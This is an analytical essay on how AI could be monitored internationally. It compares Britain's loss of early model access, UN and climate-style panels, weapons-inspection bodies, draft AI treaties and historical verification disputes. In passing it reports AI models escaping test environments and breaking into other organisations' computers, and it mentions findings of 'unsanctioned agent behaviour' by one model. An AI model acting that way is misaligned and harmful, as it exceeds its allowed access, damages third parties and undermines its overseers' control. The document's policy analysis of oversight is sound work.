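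In June of that year, the United States temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users. On September 1, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the British institute out of its pre-release testing. The institute did test GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it that same week.

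The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to Byrne, the committee chair who had complained about the meeting. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as saying that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He argued that the institute could still follow the industry's major advances by testing other companies' models. Those tests can show the general level of capability, but testing OpenAI's model wouldn't reveal a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards or a behaviour that only Anthropic's model had learned in training.

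On September 24 Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official said that Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model.

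It is less certain that the request explains what happened to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that it does, while Mint says only that Anthropic "appears" to have followed it. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, says that some British officials suspected an American request but had no confirmation. It adds that Anthropic declined to comment but had said earlier that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The official's claim about "every" new model is also hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra. American agencies may have finished testing that model first, or the policy may have been applied less strictly than the official suggested.

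Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied against the restriction. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped it, and Narayan announced the next day that British testers would have access before release. According to NDTV Profit, he said a recent summit with King Charles had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had responded to Reuters' questions about the reversal.

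Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that Britain lost access for 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without British tests 40 days before the reversal, so the practical loss was longer for at least one model. OpenAI later confirmed that the institute had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, so access to its models was working again by the end of November. That is good evidence about OpenAI, but weaker evidence about whether Anthropic will share its next restricted model.

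### What a monitor loses when it needs permission

A 40-day delay can matter a great deal in AI. The British institute found that the leading recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had about the same cyber capabilities as company-controlled models released four to seven months earlier. If that pattern continues, defenders have four to seven months to prepare for a new capability before it becomes freely available. A 40-day delay would use up between a fifth and a third of that time.

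The US government had a defensible reason for testing models first. If a model can find weaknesses in government computers, it makes sense to fix them before sharing the model more widely, even with an ally. But Britain's computers are exposed too, and the two countries could have tested the model at the same time. That would have protected both sooner, at some additional risk of a leak.

The larger difficulty would arise if Britain used its tests to support an international agreement. Burnham wants the country to act as an "honest broker" between other states. If the institute reported that American models met an agreed safety standard, but the US government chose which models it could see, other governments would have to consider that it might have seen only the reassuring ones. Its clean reports would then be less convincing, even if the institute were completely honest. The effect resembles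 the earlier example in which negotiators withheld half of an office's alarms, except that here the institute never receives the missing findings.

Companies can create a similar pressure, because a monitor that needs their cooperation has a reason to be gentle with them even if nobody makes a threat. The British institute published findings about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5 shortly before Anthropic left it out of testing for Mythos 5.1. None of the news reports links the two events, and every non-American organisation was excluded, which points to another cause. Still, the institute showed some independence by publishing the findings, and its staff now know what they would lose without access. The British government has other ties to these companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting its new AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

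Britain could require tests by law. ITPro's *Reports*, from August 2026, quotes Narayan as saying that ministers would look at regulation if it seemed useful. A law would probably work against a company that was merely reluctant, since it would lose British customers by refusing. It would do little against a direct American export ban, such as the one in June. The company would then have to break one country's law, unless it chose not to sell the model in Britain.

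The institute can also test open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and public products on the day they appear, without anyone's permission. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to do more research on verification and to help British testing firms meet common standards. They argue that it could be an honest broker, partly because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. Such work would make the institute more useful to other governments, and losing access to a single model would matter less. But it wouldn't replace early access, because a model may be dangerous well before it is released.

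Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome could be. A binding agreement could turn the permission into a right, for instance by letting the British institute test a model no later than the American agencies did. The United States could still withdraw, but it would have to do so openly, whereas in September a British parliamentary committee and the press had to find out what was going on.

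### Panels that assess published evidence

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel assesses research that others have done, so it doesn't need early access to any model. Its 40 members serve as individual experts and come from all five of the UN's regional groups. The panel supplies evidence to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN meeting where states discuss what to do, but it is formally separate from the Dialogue and doesn't negotiate there.

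The Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, five days after the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment. The panel's *Preliminary Report* warned that current safeguards can't keep pace with the growth in AI's capabilities. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late if they wait until it is clear. For a small country without its own testing institute, an independent summary like this may be the only alternative to relying on companies or larger powers.

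The *International AI Safety Report* does a similar job outside the UN. Governments commissioned it at the British summit of November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. Around 30 governments, including China's, have nominated experts to advise the writers, but they don't approve the text. The secretariat is based in Britain's AI Security Institute. Bengio also belongs to the UN panel, so agreement between the two reports isn't wholly independent confirmation.

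The access problem affects both panels. Researchers can publish only what they can study, and some of the best public evidence about unreleased models comes from institutes such as Britain's. If those institutes lose access, the panels will have less evidence to review a few months later. A panel could usefully report that evidence is missing, but it couldn't supply that evidence itself.

### The climate panel's line-by-line approval

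The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is a common model for proposed AI panels. Scientists write its long reports, which go through several rounds of review. Governments then meet to approve the short "summary for policymakers" line by line. This requires consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence, but the scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying report. Governments accept the long report as a whole without negotiating its wording.

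The procedure gives the summaries unusual political weight. Once a government's delegates have agreed to a sentence, the government would find it awkward to reject the finding at the next climate conference. Negotiators can start from an agreed account of the science and argue about who should do what.

It also lets governments remove findings they dislike. In 2014 they cut a summary's figures on greenhouse gas emissions from richer and poorer groups of countries. Negotiators were arguing about who should make the largest reductions, and the figures bore on that question. The figures stayed in the long report, but ministers were most likely to read the summary.

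Line-by-line approval would probably be harder for AI than for climate change, because a climate finding usually concerns the whole world or a large region, while a finding about frontier models may concern two companies in one country. If testers found that a company's newest model could break into a well-protected network, the company's government would have commercial and military reasons to soften the sentence reporting it, and the company would have told the government's diplomats what to say. Other governments might want the sentence to sound more alarming than the test justified.

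The procedure is also slow. The climate panel completed its fifth overall synthesis in 2014 and its sixth in 2023. Line-by-line approval accounted for only a small part of this nine-year gap, which had several causes, including the amount of research to review. An AI panel on the same schedule would have left governments relying on a description of 2014 models until 2023.

| Body | Created or commissioned | Assessments | Who approves the text |
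|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel | 1988 | First report in 1990; overall syntheses in 2014 and 2023 | Governments approve the summary line by line |
| *International AI Safety Report* | November 2023 | Interim report in May 2024; full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 | The expert writers |
| UN scientific panel on AI | August 2025 | Preliminary report in July 2026; next report due for May 2027 | The panel |

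The UN panel took 309 days from its creation to produce its first report. Much of that time went on choosing the members. The General Assembly appointed them only in February 2026 and they first met in person in April, so they wrote the report quickly. The next report will inform the second Dialogue, which will be held in New York in May 2027, about ten months after the first.

Even ten months is long compared with the four to seven months that open models took to match the leading controlled models on cyber tasks. A developer could release a new capability just after one UN report, and an open equivalent might be available to download before the next. The panel plans to publish shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects, which should help if it can issue them without waiting for governments. A national institute can move much faster. Britain's institute told the prime minister in a letter on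 November 29, 2026, that AI capabilities might outpace people's ability to control them, and the government published the letter the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute called this conclusion highly uncertain.

A British letter can represent only British views. The UN panel has much wider backing: the General Assembly voted 117 to two in favour of its members, with the United States and Paraguay against. That would be a strong endorsement of a declaration of general principles, but for an agreement on frontier models, the objection of the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, may matter more than the support of all the other countries.

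Governments could set up a panel that has wide support and can still publish quickly. They would approve the members, the questions and the conflict-of-interest rules in advance, then let the experts publish without government approval of the text. If negotiators later needed an agreed statement of facts, governments could approve just a few findings from the published reports. Delegates would still argue over the wording, but the experts' version would already be public.

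### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. Chinese officials said it would promote joint innovation, help poorer countries benefit from AI, and bring national rules closer together.

These are mostly the tasks of a development agency and a diplomatic forum. China's plan did not include inspectors, tests of unreleased models or a register of chips, so the proposed organisation would not monitor AI. It might still affect monitoring, because many governments have no frontier companies and worry more about being left out of AI than about secret training runs. They might accept rules on chips or data centres more readily from an organisation that also offered them training and computing power.

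A headquarters in Shanghai would raise the same doubts about independence as a British institute that depends on Washington. The host government could influence appointments, visas and funding, and foreign companies would hesitate to send the organisation sensitive information. China could answer some of these doubts by accepting an international staff and opening its own laboratories to the same tests as laboratories in other countries. Without these steps, the organisation could host talks on AI, but countries would still have to get evidence about Chinese models from other sources.

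## Who collects the evidence and who judges it

At the three main international organisations that monitor weapons, civil servants gather the evidence and governments formally decide whether a country has broken the rules. The organisations differ in how much their staff may conclude before governments take over, and in how easily a suspected country can keep inspectors out. Both differences would matter a great deal if a limit on training runs were in force and analysts found another undeclared data centre.

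### Three sets of rules

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Its inspectors report to the director general, who reports to a Board of Governors of 35 member states. The Board decides by majority vote whether a country is complying, and reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. No country has a veto, and abstentions don't count. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting.

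Inspectors routinely visit declared nuclear sites. If the agency suspects something elsewhere, it can request a special inspection, and the Board can tell the country that access is urgent. The country can still refuse, as North Korea did in 1993, but it can't stop the Board from finding it in non-compliance for refusing. The finding may have little practical effect. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council and the General Assembly in 2003, and Ifft noted two years later that neither had acted.

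The test ban treaty leaves more of the work to its members. They receive the network's raw data and can send other relevant data to the centre in Vienna, whose experts will analyse it free of charge. If the treaty enters into force, a member that suspects a test could request an inspection based on the network's data or its own lawfully collected intelligence. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council would then have to approve the inspection within 96 hours.

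When a decision requires a fixed number of votes, an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. Thirty out of 51 is 59%, or 21 votes on a board of 35, so the 19 votes against Iran would not have been enough.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the opposite rule. Any member that suspects a violation can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, and it goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Stopping it takes three quarters of the Council, or 31 of its 41 members, who must consider the request frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. On paper, this is the hardest of the three systems for a suspected country to obstruct. Yet no government demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. A public accusation harms diplomatic relations however easy the procedure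 is, and governments seem to have preferred quieter inquiries.

The OPCW has also gone furthest in letting its staff draw conclusions. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end a joint UN and OPCW team that had blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks. In June 2018 the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto in that organisation, voted 82 to 24 to let its secretariat identify the attackers. In its first report, in April 2020, the secretariat's new team identified the Syrian air force as the attacker. Syria and Russia rejected the findings. The team had no authority to declare Syria in breach of the treaty, and the member states themselves suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021.

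Even so, naming the attacker left governments little to decide except how to respond, because any use of chemical weapons is illegal. A report that a company had trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have much the same effect under a treaty with a limit of 10²⁶. If the treaty used a vaguer standard, such as a ban on "dangerous" models, the staff could describe what a model did in their tests, but governments would still have to decide whether the model was illegal.

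### Whether organisations should give verdicts

The US government has generally maintained that international organisations shouldn't make compliance judgments. According to Ifft, it has also welcomed their work when it supported American conclusions and belittled it when it didn't. He thinks the organisations should judge compliance, mainly because few countries can assess the other parties to a treaty for themselves, as each is supposed to do. Ifft asks how Bolivia could reach an informed view on the technical details of what Iran is accused of doing. Small countries already rely on the treaty organisations, which have the expertise and which the parties created for this purpose. Ifft also wrote that, after the United States failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, most of the world would trust a respected international body more than any single country.

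Ifft adds, however, that an organisation may know enough to say that a country has broken the rules, but should be careful about certifying that a country has kept them. Its inspectors may have visited the wrong site or gone on the wrong day, and governments may have withheld relevant intelligence. It can still report that it looked into an accusation and found nothing to support it. Governments would have to accept such a result even about a country they distrusted. Ifft objects when governments tell organisations to avoid verdicts and then complain when one doesn't find a country in violation.

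Ifft uses "organisations" to mean the boards and councils of member states as well as the technical staff, and his reasons don't apply equally to both. Expertise is a reason to listen to the staff, but board members are government representatives, and the 11 abstentions on Iran probably had as much to do with foreign policy as with uranium. A board adds authority, since a country can't easily dismiss a finding that 19 governments have endorsed. An AI agency could use both the staff's expertise and the board's authority if the staff published their technical finding, with a stated level of confidence, before the member states voted. Governments could still refuse to act on the finding, but everyone would know what the staff had told them.

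If the staff found no violations, they would also have to say what they had checked and what they could have missed. A report that they had found no forbidden training run would mean little on its own. It would mean more if they added that they had read the power records of 45 of the 50 declared data centres, and that they had no way of finding a hidden site with fewer than 10,000 chips.

An international body can't do all this with only its own evidence, because governments own the best satellites and won't reveal everything they know. Ifft suggests that governments give inspectors the location of a suspicious site without explaining how they found it. Such tips are less convincing than a full explanation, but he expects inspectors to learn over time which governments' tips are reliable. This would suit large data centres, which inspectors can check once they have an address. It would work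 less well for a claim that a company had secretly made its training methods more efficient, because there would be no building to visit.

### MIRI's two draft treaties

MIRI has proposed similar limits on AI in two draft treaties that would create very different institutions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would set up an International Superintelligence Agency modelled partly on the OPCW. The other draft, by Scher and colleagues, would establish a coalition jointly controlled by the United States and China.

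In the first draft, a conference of all the parties, with one vote each, would set the agency's policy and adopt its budget. A council of 15 would supervise the technical staff. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the conference would elect the other ten members for two-year terms. Eight votes could approve a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. No council member would have a veto, but the main text has no rule to stop a suspected member from voting on its own case.

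A suspected country might still be able to delay the inspection. Both it and the country that called for the inspection would have to approve the inspectors, so it could reject one team after another while it moved the chips elsewhere. The agency is supposed to keep lists of inspectors whom the parties have already accepted, but that would solve the problem only if a country couldn't withdraw its acceptance once the council had voted. Under a similar rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, members can object to inspectors when the organisation first proposes them, but not after learning that an inspection is coming.

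Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every inspection. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. France or India could request an inspection but would have no vote, even on an inspection of its own data centres.

The two drafts also treat raw data differently. The agency would keep the details of a declared training run to itself unless it concluded that the run violated the treaty, and would then give every party enough information to judge for itself. The coalition's technical body would pass everything it received or produced, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on doing their own analysis. Other countries would have no such right to the data.

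Both drafts would let the technical staff pause a training run if the model showed worrying capabilities or behaviour, a power no weapons inspector has over a suspected nuclear test. The treaty would also require developers to submit their training code before any run near the upper end of what it allows. If the agency didn't reply within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, though the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked. The coalition draft is stricter, because an American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing.

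In the coalition, however, each council member can veto any decision by the technical body, and the draft makes no exception for these orders. China could stop an American run before it started, but the United States could veto a pause that the staff ordered halfway through. This may be an oversight, since the run would be most worrying at that point. The draft already lets the head of the technical body tighten the compute limits for 30 days without the council's approval, and the same rule could cover an order to pause.

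On paper, the agency's council could find a country in violation by a simple majority. It could then require closer monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend action that might include cyberattacks or military strikes. The coalition's council would have the same options but need consensus, so it could never find the United States or China in violation without that country's own vote. Each country would have to rely on the other's fear of its response. Scher and colleagues make this explicit by allowing a party with credible evidence to act alone as a last resort, with the council reviewing the action afterwards.

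The vetoes are partly a political concession. Neither country would find it easy to sign a treaty that let eight others send inspectors into its data centres, some of which do military work. Both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose rule on challenge inspections is even less favourable to the suspect, but they accepted that rule in the 1990s, when relations were better and chemical weapons mattered less to their power than AI does now. The agency's rule therefore has a precedent, but these differences make it difficult to negotiate.

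### Starting with less

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from what governments already have. His proposed International AI Agency would develop in five phases:

1. National institutes test the newest models.
2. The institutes share information and agree on methods through their international network.
3. Governments use AI summits to turn these methods into common standards.
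4. Monitors check whether countries and companies follow the standards. They begin with easy questions, such as whether a company has published the safety policy it promised, and later test ways to monitor chips remotely.
5. Inspectors try out audits of the largest data centres.

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, expects this to take a long time. The IAEA took 13 years after its founding to agree on its model rules for inspections. Like the IAEA, the agency he proposes would promote the technology it monitored, by helping countries gain skills and computing power.

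By late 2026 the first two phases were partly complete, since the institutes test models and compare methods, but the dispute over Britain's early access showed how fragile they are. Belfield thought an agency of American allies without China was more likely than one that included both the United States and China. He cited the general hostility between the two countries, China's objections to American export controls on chips, and Western fears of Chinese espionage. Britain's loss of access suggests that leaving China out would not remove every conflict.

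He describes the agency's tasks in more detail than how it would be governed, and sets out no board or voting rule. This gap is serious because he also proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would refuse to export large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not comply with the agency's standards. A finding of non-compliance could then cut a country off from frontier AI, whereas an IAEA finding leads only to a referral to the UN. If a board of chip-exporting countries made that finding, its members could be tempted to vote against a commercial rival.

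On October 13, 2026, a group of AI scientists made a more limited proposal. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* counts 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's best-known researchers. They were responding to a series of incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. Their letter recommended keeping models with strong hacking skills off outside networks by default. It also called for an international body to standardise safer ways of giving such models access and to record containment failures. Developers would have to report these failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

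The three recommendations include no inspectors and no procedure for deciding who was at fault. The body would therefore avoid most arguments over votes and vetoes, but it would struggle to catch a company that did not report a failure. It might learn of some unreported failures from the victims of break-ins. A public register would at least give other investigators something to check.

According to CNA, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. If he is right, that is still a reason to record them, since engineers at other companies could avoid the same mistakes. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the EU AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. But the law doesn't require a laboratory to report a failure in a model it neither sells nor uses in Europe.

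| Body or proposal | Who sees the detailed evidence | Who can start an inspection on suspicion | Who judges | Can the suspected country block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Agency staff | The agency requests it, and the Board can insist | Board, by a majority of those voting | It can refuse entry, but not veto a finding |
| Test ban treaty, once in force | All member states | Any member, with 30 of 51 council votes | Member states | Not alone |
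| OPCW | Mainly the secretariat | Any member, unless 31 of 41 council members object | Member states, after staff report | Not alone |
| MIRI's agency draft | Agency staff, then all parties if they find a violation | A party or the agency's analysts propose it, and eight of 15 council members approve | Council, by majority | No veto, but it must accept the inspectors |
| MIRI's coalition draft | Technical staff, the United States and China | A party or the technical body's analysts propose it, and both powers approve | The United States and China together | Yes, if it is one of the two |
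| Belfield's agency | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Scientists' letter | The new body, and eventually the public | Nobody | Nobody | It could fail to report |

### Objections to an "IAEA for AI"

The comparison with nuclear weapons has political appeal. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported in September that one contender for secretary-general had made it. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency is unlikely. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he calls verification of a comprehensive ban practically impossible because advanced projects may be secret, the technology spreads quickly among many users, and developers can build it into many kinds of civilian and military systems.

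Belfield replies to this kind of criticism by separating a model from the process of making it. Anyone can copy a finished model, but training a frontier model takes rare chips, large buildings and a lot of electricity. He points out that many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control because of their civilian and military uses has six to 59 manufacturers. By this measure, AI is easier to control than nuclear technology.

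His reply works for training but not for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues, who want a much stricter agreement than he does, concede that if somebody trains a model capable of causing a catastrophe, governments will have to control its use, which would require more invasive measures. They also expect monitoring to become harder as chips spread. Kozyulin's objection is therefore weak against a limit on only the largest training runs, stronger against a low limit that small sites could break, and very strong against recalling models that people have already downloaded.

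Other critics say that governments don't agree enough about the danger to create an agency. Belfield found in 2024 that the leading states already agreed to a remarkable extent that frontier AI could threaten national security. A year later, Scher and colleagues judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt AI development. These views are compatible, and governments that see some danger may share test results long before they let in foreign inspectors, which is a reason to build the agency in stages. Belfield also hopes that evidence from the tests will narrow the disagreement.

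Belfield defends the IAEA against critics who consider it a failure, arguing that most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards and detecting non-compliance, and that 178 countries have joined. North Korea still built nuclear weapons, but the IAEA's Board had reported it to the UN, where governments failed to act. Better inspectors would not have solved that problem, and an AI agency would face it too.

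### Whether rivals would admit inspectors

Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control for much of the Cold War. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the biological weapons treaty because they feared for their trade secrets. AI companies would have the same fear, and the coalition draft would give them good reason for it. Training code and data are among their most valuable secrets, and Chinese officials would be present when inspectors examined them in American data centres, as American officials would be in Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

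Inspectors don't need to see everything. Belfield would have them visit only the largest sites and examine randomly chosen chips or racks to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Under MIRI's coalition draft, inspectors would look at the code and data on site or through an approved secure system, and could not take storage devices away. The later history of arms control is also encouraging, since the Soviet Union eventually accepted inspections, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty.

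Protecting secrets would also make a refusal more informative. Suppose again that the chance of a violation is 10% before a request for an inspection, and that a guilty country refuses 90% of such requests. If innocent countries refuse 30% of them, to protect their companies, the chance of a violation after a refusal is

0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 25%.

A country that refused an inspection would probably be innocent. If better protection for secrets meant that innocent countries refused only 5% of the time, the chance of a violation after a refusal would rise to 67%. These figures are illustrative, but a veto seems to do less harm when honest countries have little reason to use it. After a refusal, inspectors would still not know what was inside the building.

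### Keeping the body alive

A monitor can also lose its mandate, as the UN's panel of experts on North Korea did. The Security Council created the panel in 2009 to report on how well countries were enforcing its sanctions, and had to renew the panel's mandate every year. In its later years the panel had eight experts, including one each from the United States, China and Russia. In early 2024 it was looking into reports that North Korea was supplying weapons to Russia for use in Ukraine. On March 28, Russia, which had wanted the Council to reconsider the sanctions themselves every year, vetoed the renewal. Thirteen of the 15 members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

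The sanctions remained because they have no expiry date, and Russia can't repeal them without the consent of the United States, Britain and France, which also have vetoes. The body that monitored the sanctions had to be renewed, so a veto ended it.

In October 2024, 11 countries set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. They are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Russia can't veto the team's work, and its first report, in May 2025, dealt with military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. But the team has no UN mandate, and all its members are on the same side of the dispute. The old panel's findings were harder for Russia and China to dismiss as Western propaganda, because a Russian and a Chinese expert had usually accepted them.

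An AI monitor would be safer if it continued until its members voted to close it. Both MIRI drafts have unlimited duration, but that alone might not protect the coalition. The coalition's council has to adopt the budget by consensus, so either of the two countries could leave the technical body without money. The treaty could keep the previous year's budget in force, adjusted for inflation, until the two countries agreed on a new one.

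The coalition would depend on its two leading members for all its regular funding, so if they paid equal shares and one stopped, it would lose half. Members' contributions to the agency would be based on the UN scale, which currently assigns 22% to the United States and about 20% to China, so the agency would lose less if either withheld payment. It could still run short of money if both did.

Members can also put pressure on a monitor through its leader. In April 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the OPCW's first director general, in the middle of his second term. The Americans accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said they objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which could have led to inspections there. The vote was 48 to seven, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the countries present voted to remove him.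 An international labour tribunal later ruled that his dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he didn't get his job back.

MIRI's agency draft would require a two-thirds majority of the council to appoint or remove the head. The coalition draft would require both countries to agree, so neither could alone remove a director general it disliked. But both drafts limit the head to a four-year term that the council can renew once, which gives the head a reason to avoid offending the countries whose votes are needed for renewal. A single, longer term would remove that reason. The treaty should also let the head stay on until a successor takes over, or one member could leave the post empty.

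Independent inspectors would also be hard to find, because most people who understand frontier AI well enough to inspect it work for the companies or for governments. The first UN inspectorate for Iraq depended heavily on experts on loan from governments, and in 1999 American officials admitted that US intelligence had used the inspectorate as cover for spying. Its successor employed inspectors directly. An AI agency could borrow engineers from the companies quickly and cheaply, but an engineer who expected to return to OpenAI might go easy on OpenAI or learn too much about its competitors.

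An AI agency would do better to employ its staff directly, bar them from inspecting a former employer, and require a waiting period before they join a company they have inspected. The OPCW has generally limited its staff to seven years, which prevents them from becoming too comfortable but also means it must keep replacing its experts. An AI agency might lose people even without such a limit, since the companies could pay them much more.

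Ifft argues that treaty organisations must be able to keep out spies and protect confidential information, and must show governments that they can. The OPCW has kept secret the name of a country that declared chemical weapons, as the treaty allows. An AI agency holding the training code of every leading company would be a far more tempting target for thieves. The agency could reduce the risk by leaving the code at the data centres, letting inspectors examine it there under supervision, and keeping only the records needed to support a finding.

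## How earlier monitors handled disputed evidence

A government accused of cheating can dispute the data, what the data mean, or what the rule covers. Suppose inspectors find signs of an illegal training run in a data centre's power records. The government could claim that the records are false, accept them but insist that the chips were only serving customers, or admit to the training but argue that the agreement doesn't cover it. Better instruments may settle a dispute over the data, but they can't show what the negotiators meant by a word in the treaty.

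Weapons monitors have faced all of these disputes, sometimes within a single case.

### North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. North Korea claimed that its new plant had extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams, far too little for a bomb.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from the process. Such samples can show when plutonium was purified, because one form of it turns into americium at a rate of about 5% a year, and purifying removes the americium. The more americium has built up, the longer ago the purification took place. The agency's analyses suggested that North Korea had extracted plutonium several times. In a briefing to the UN Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), the agency's head, Hans Blix, compared the declared plutonium and the declared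 waste to two gloves that didn't match. The mismatch suggested that North Korea had both plutonium and waste that it had not declared.

The samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The missing waste might show this, because a large volume is hard to hide. By Blix's figures, each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The declared 90 grams would have left about 18 cubic metres, and eight kilograms, the amount the agency treats as enough for a bomb, would have left about 1,600.

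In September 1992 two agency officials visited a building that North Korea described as having one storey. They later saw satellite pictures, taken during its construction, that showed a lower storey, by then buried, with a layout suited to storing nuclear waste. Other pictures showed a nearby site being covered with earth, trees and shrubs. According to an account on a United Nations website, the pictures came from the United States. The agency had its own reasons to take them seriously, since it had already concluded from its samples that some waste was missing. It didn't treat every site as suspicious, and the same officials ruled out another site they visited that month.

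The agency first made informal requests. On February 9, 1993, after months of talks, it formally asked for a special inspection of the two sites, and North Korea replied that they were military. Blix then showed the satellite pictures to the agency's Board of Governors in a closed session. A speaker familiar with the meeting says, in a recollection published by the American government laboratory PNNL, that the Board had never seen such a presentation and that the pictures were enough to persuade it. The Board called for access without a vote. North Korea announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on April 1 the Board found it in non-compliance.

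The Board found that North Korea had broken its duty to cooperate and that the agency could not verify where all the plutonium had gone. This was a careful way to judge a case with incomplete data, since the Board didn't have to decide whether the country had a bomb, but it left the main question open. The Security Council asked North Korea to admit the inspectors and imposed no sanctions. In May 1994 the dispute moved to the reactor, where inspectors had been unable to take proper samples. Blix warned that they might lose the chance to find out whether North Korea had diverted plutonium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994). An American deal that October froze North Korea's plutonium production but put off inspection of the waste sites for years. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, before they had sampled either site.

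### The 150-kiloton limit

In the 1980s, American and Soviet seismologists broadly agreed on how strongly Soviet nuclear tests shook the ground, but disagreed about how large an explosion it took to cause that much shaking.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. From 1976 both countries said they were observing the limit, although the US Senate had not approved the treaty. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of a "likely violation", wording that The Foreign Service Journal gives as an example of the caveats in American compliance findings.

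Seismologists estimate the size of a distant explosion from its P waves, which are compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth. They convert the strength of these waves into a magnitude, *m*, on a logarithmic scale, and then convert the magnitude into a yield, *Y*, in kilotons. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each country's main test site:

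Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

For a Soviet test with a magnitude of 6.0, the Nevada formula gives a log₁₀ Y of (6.0 − 3.92) / 0.81, or 2.57, which is a yield of about 370 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk formula gives (6.0 − 4.45) / 0.75, or 2.07, which is about 117 kilotons. The first yield is about two and a half times the limit, and the second is legal. The formulas would disagree about whether a test was legal at any magnitude between about 5.7 and 6.1. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) has another pair of formulas, which give about 300 and 103 kilotons for the same reading, so the problem doesn't depend on one set of numbers.

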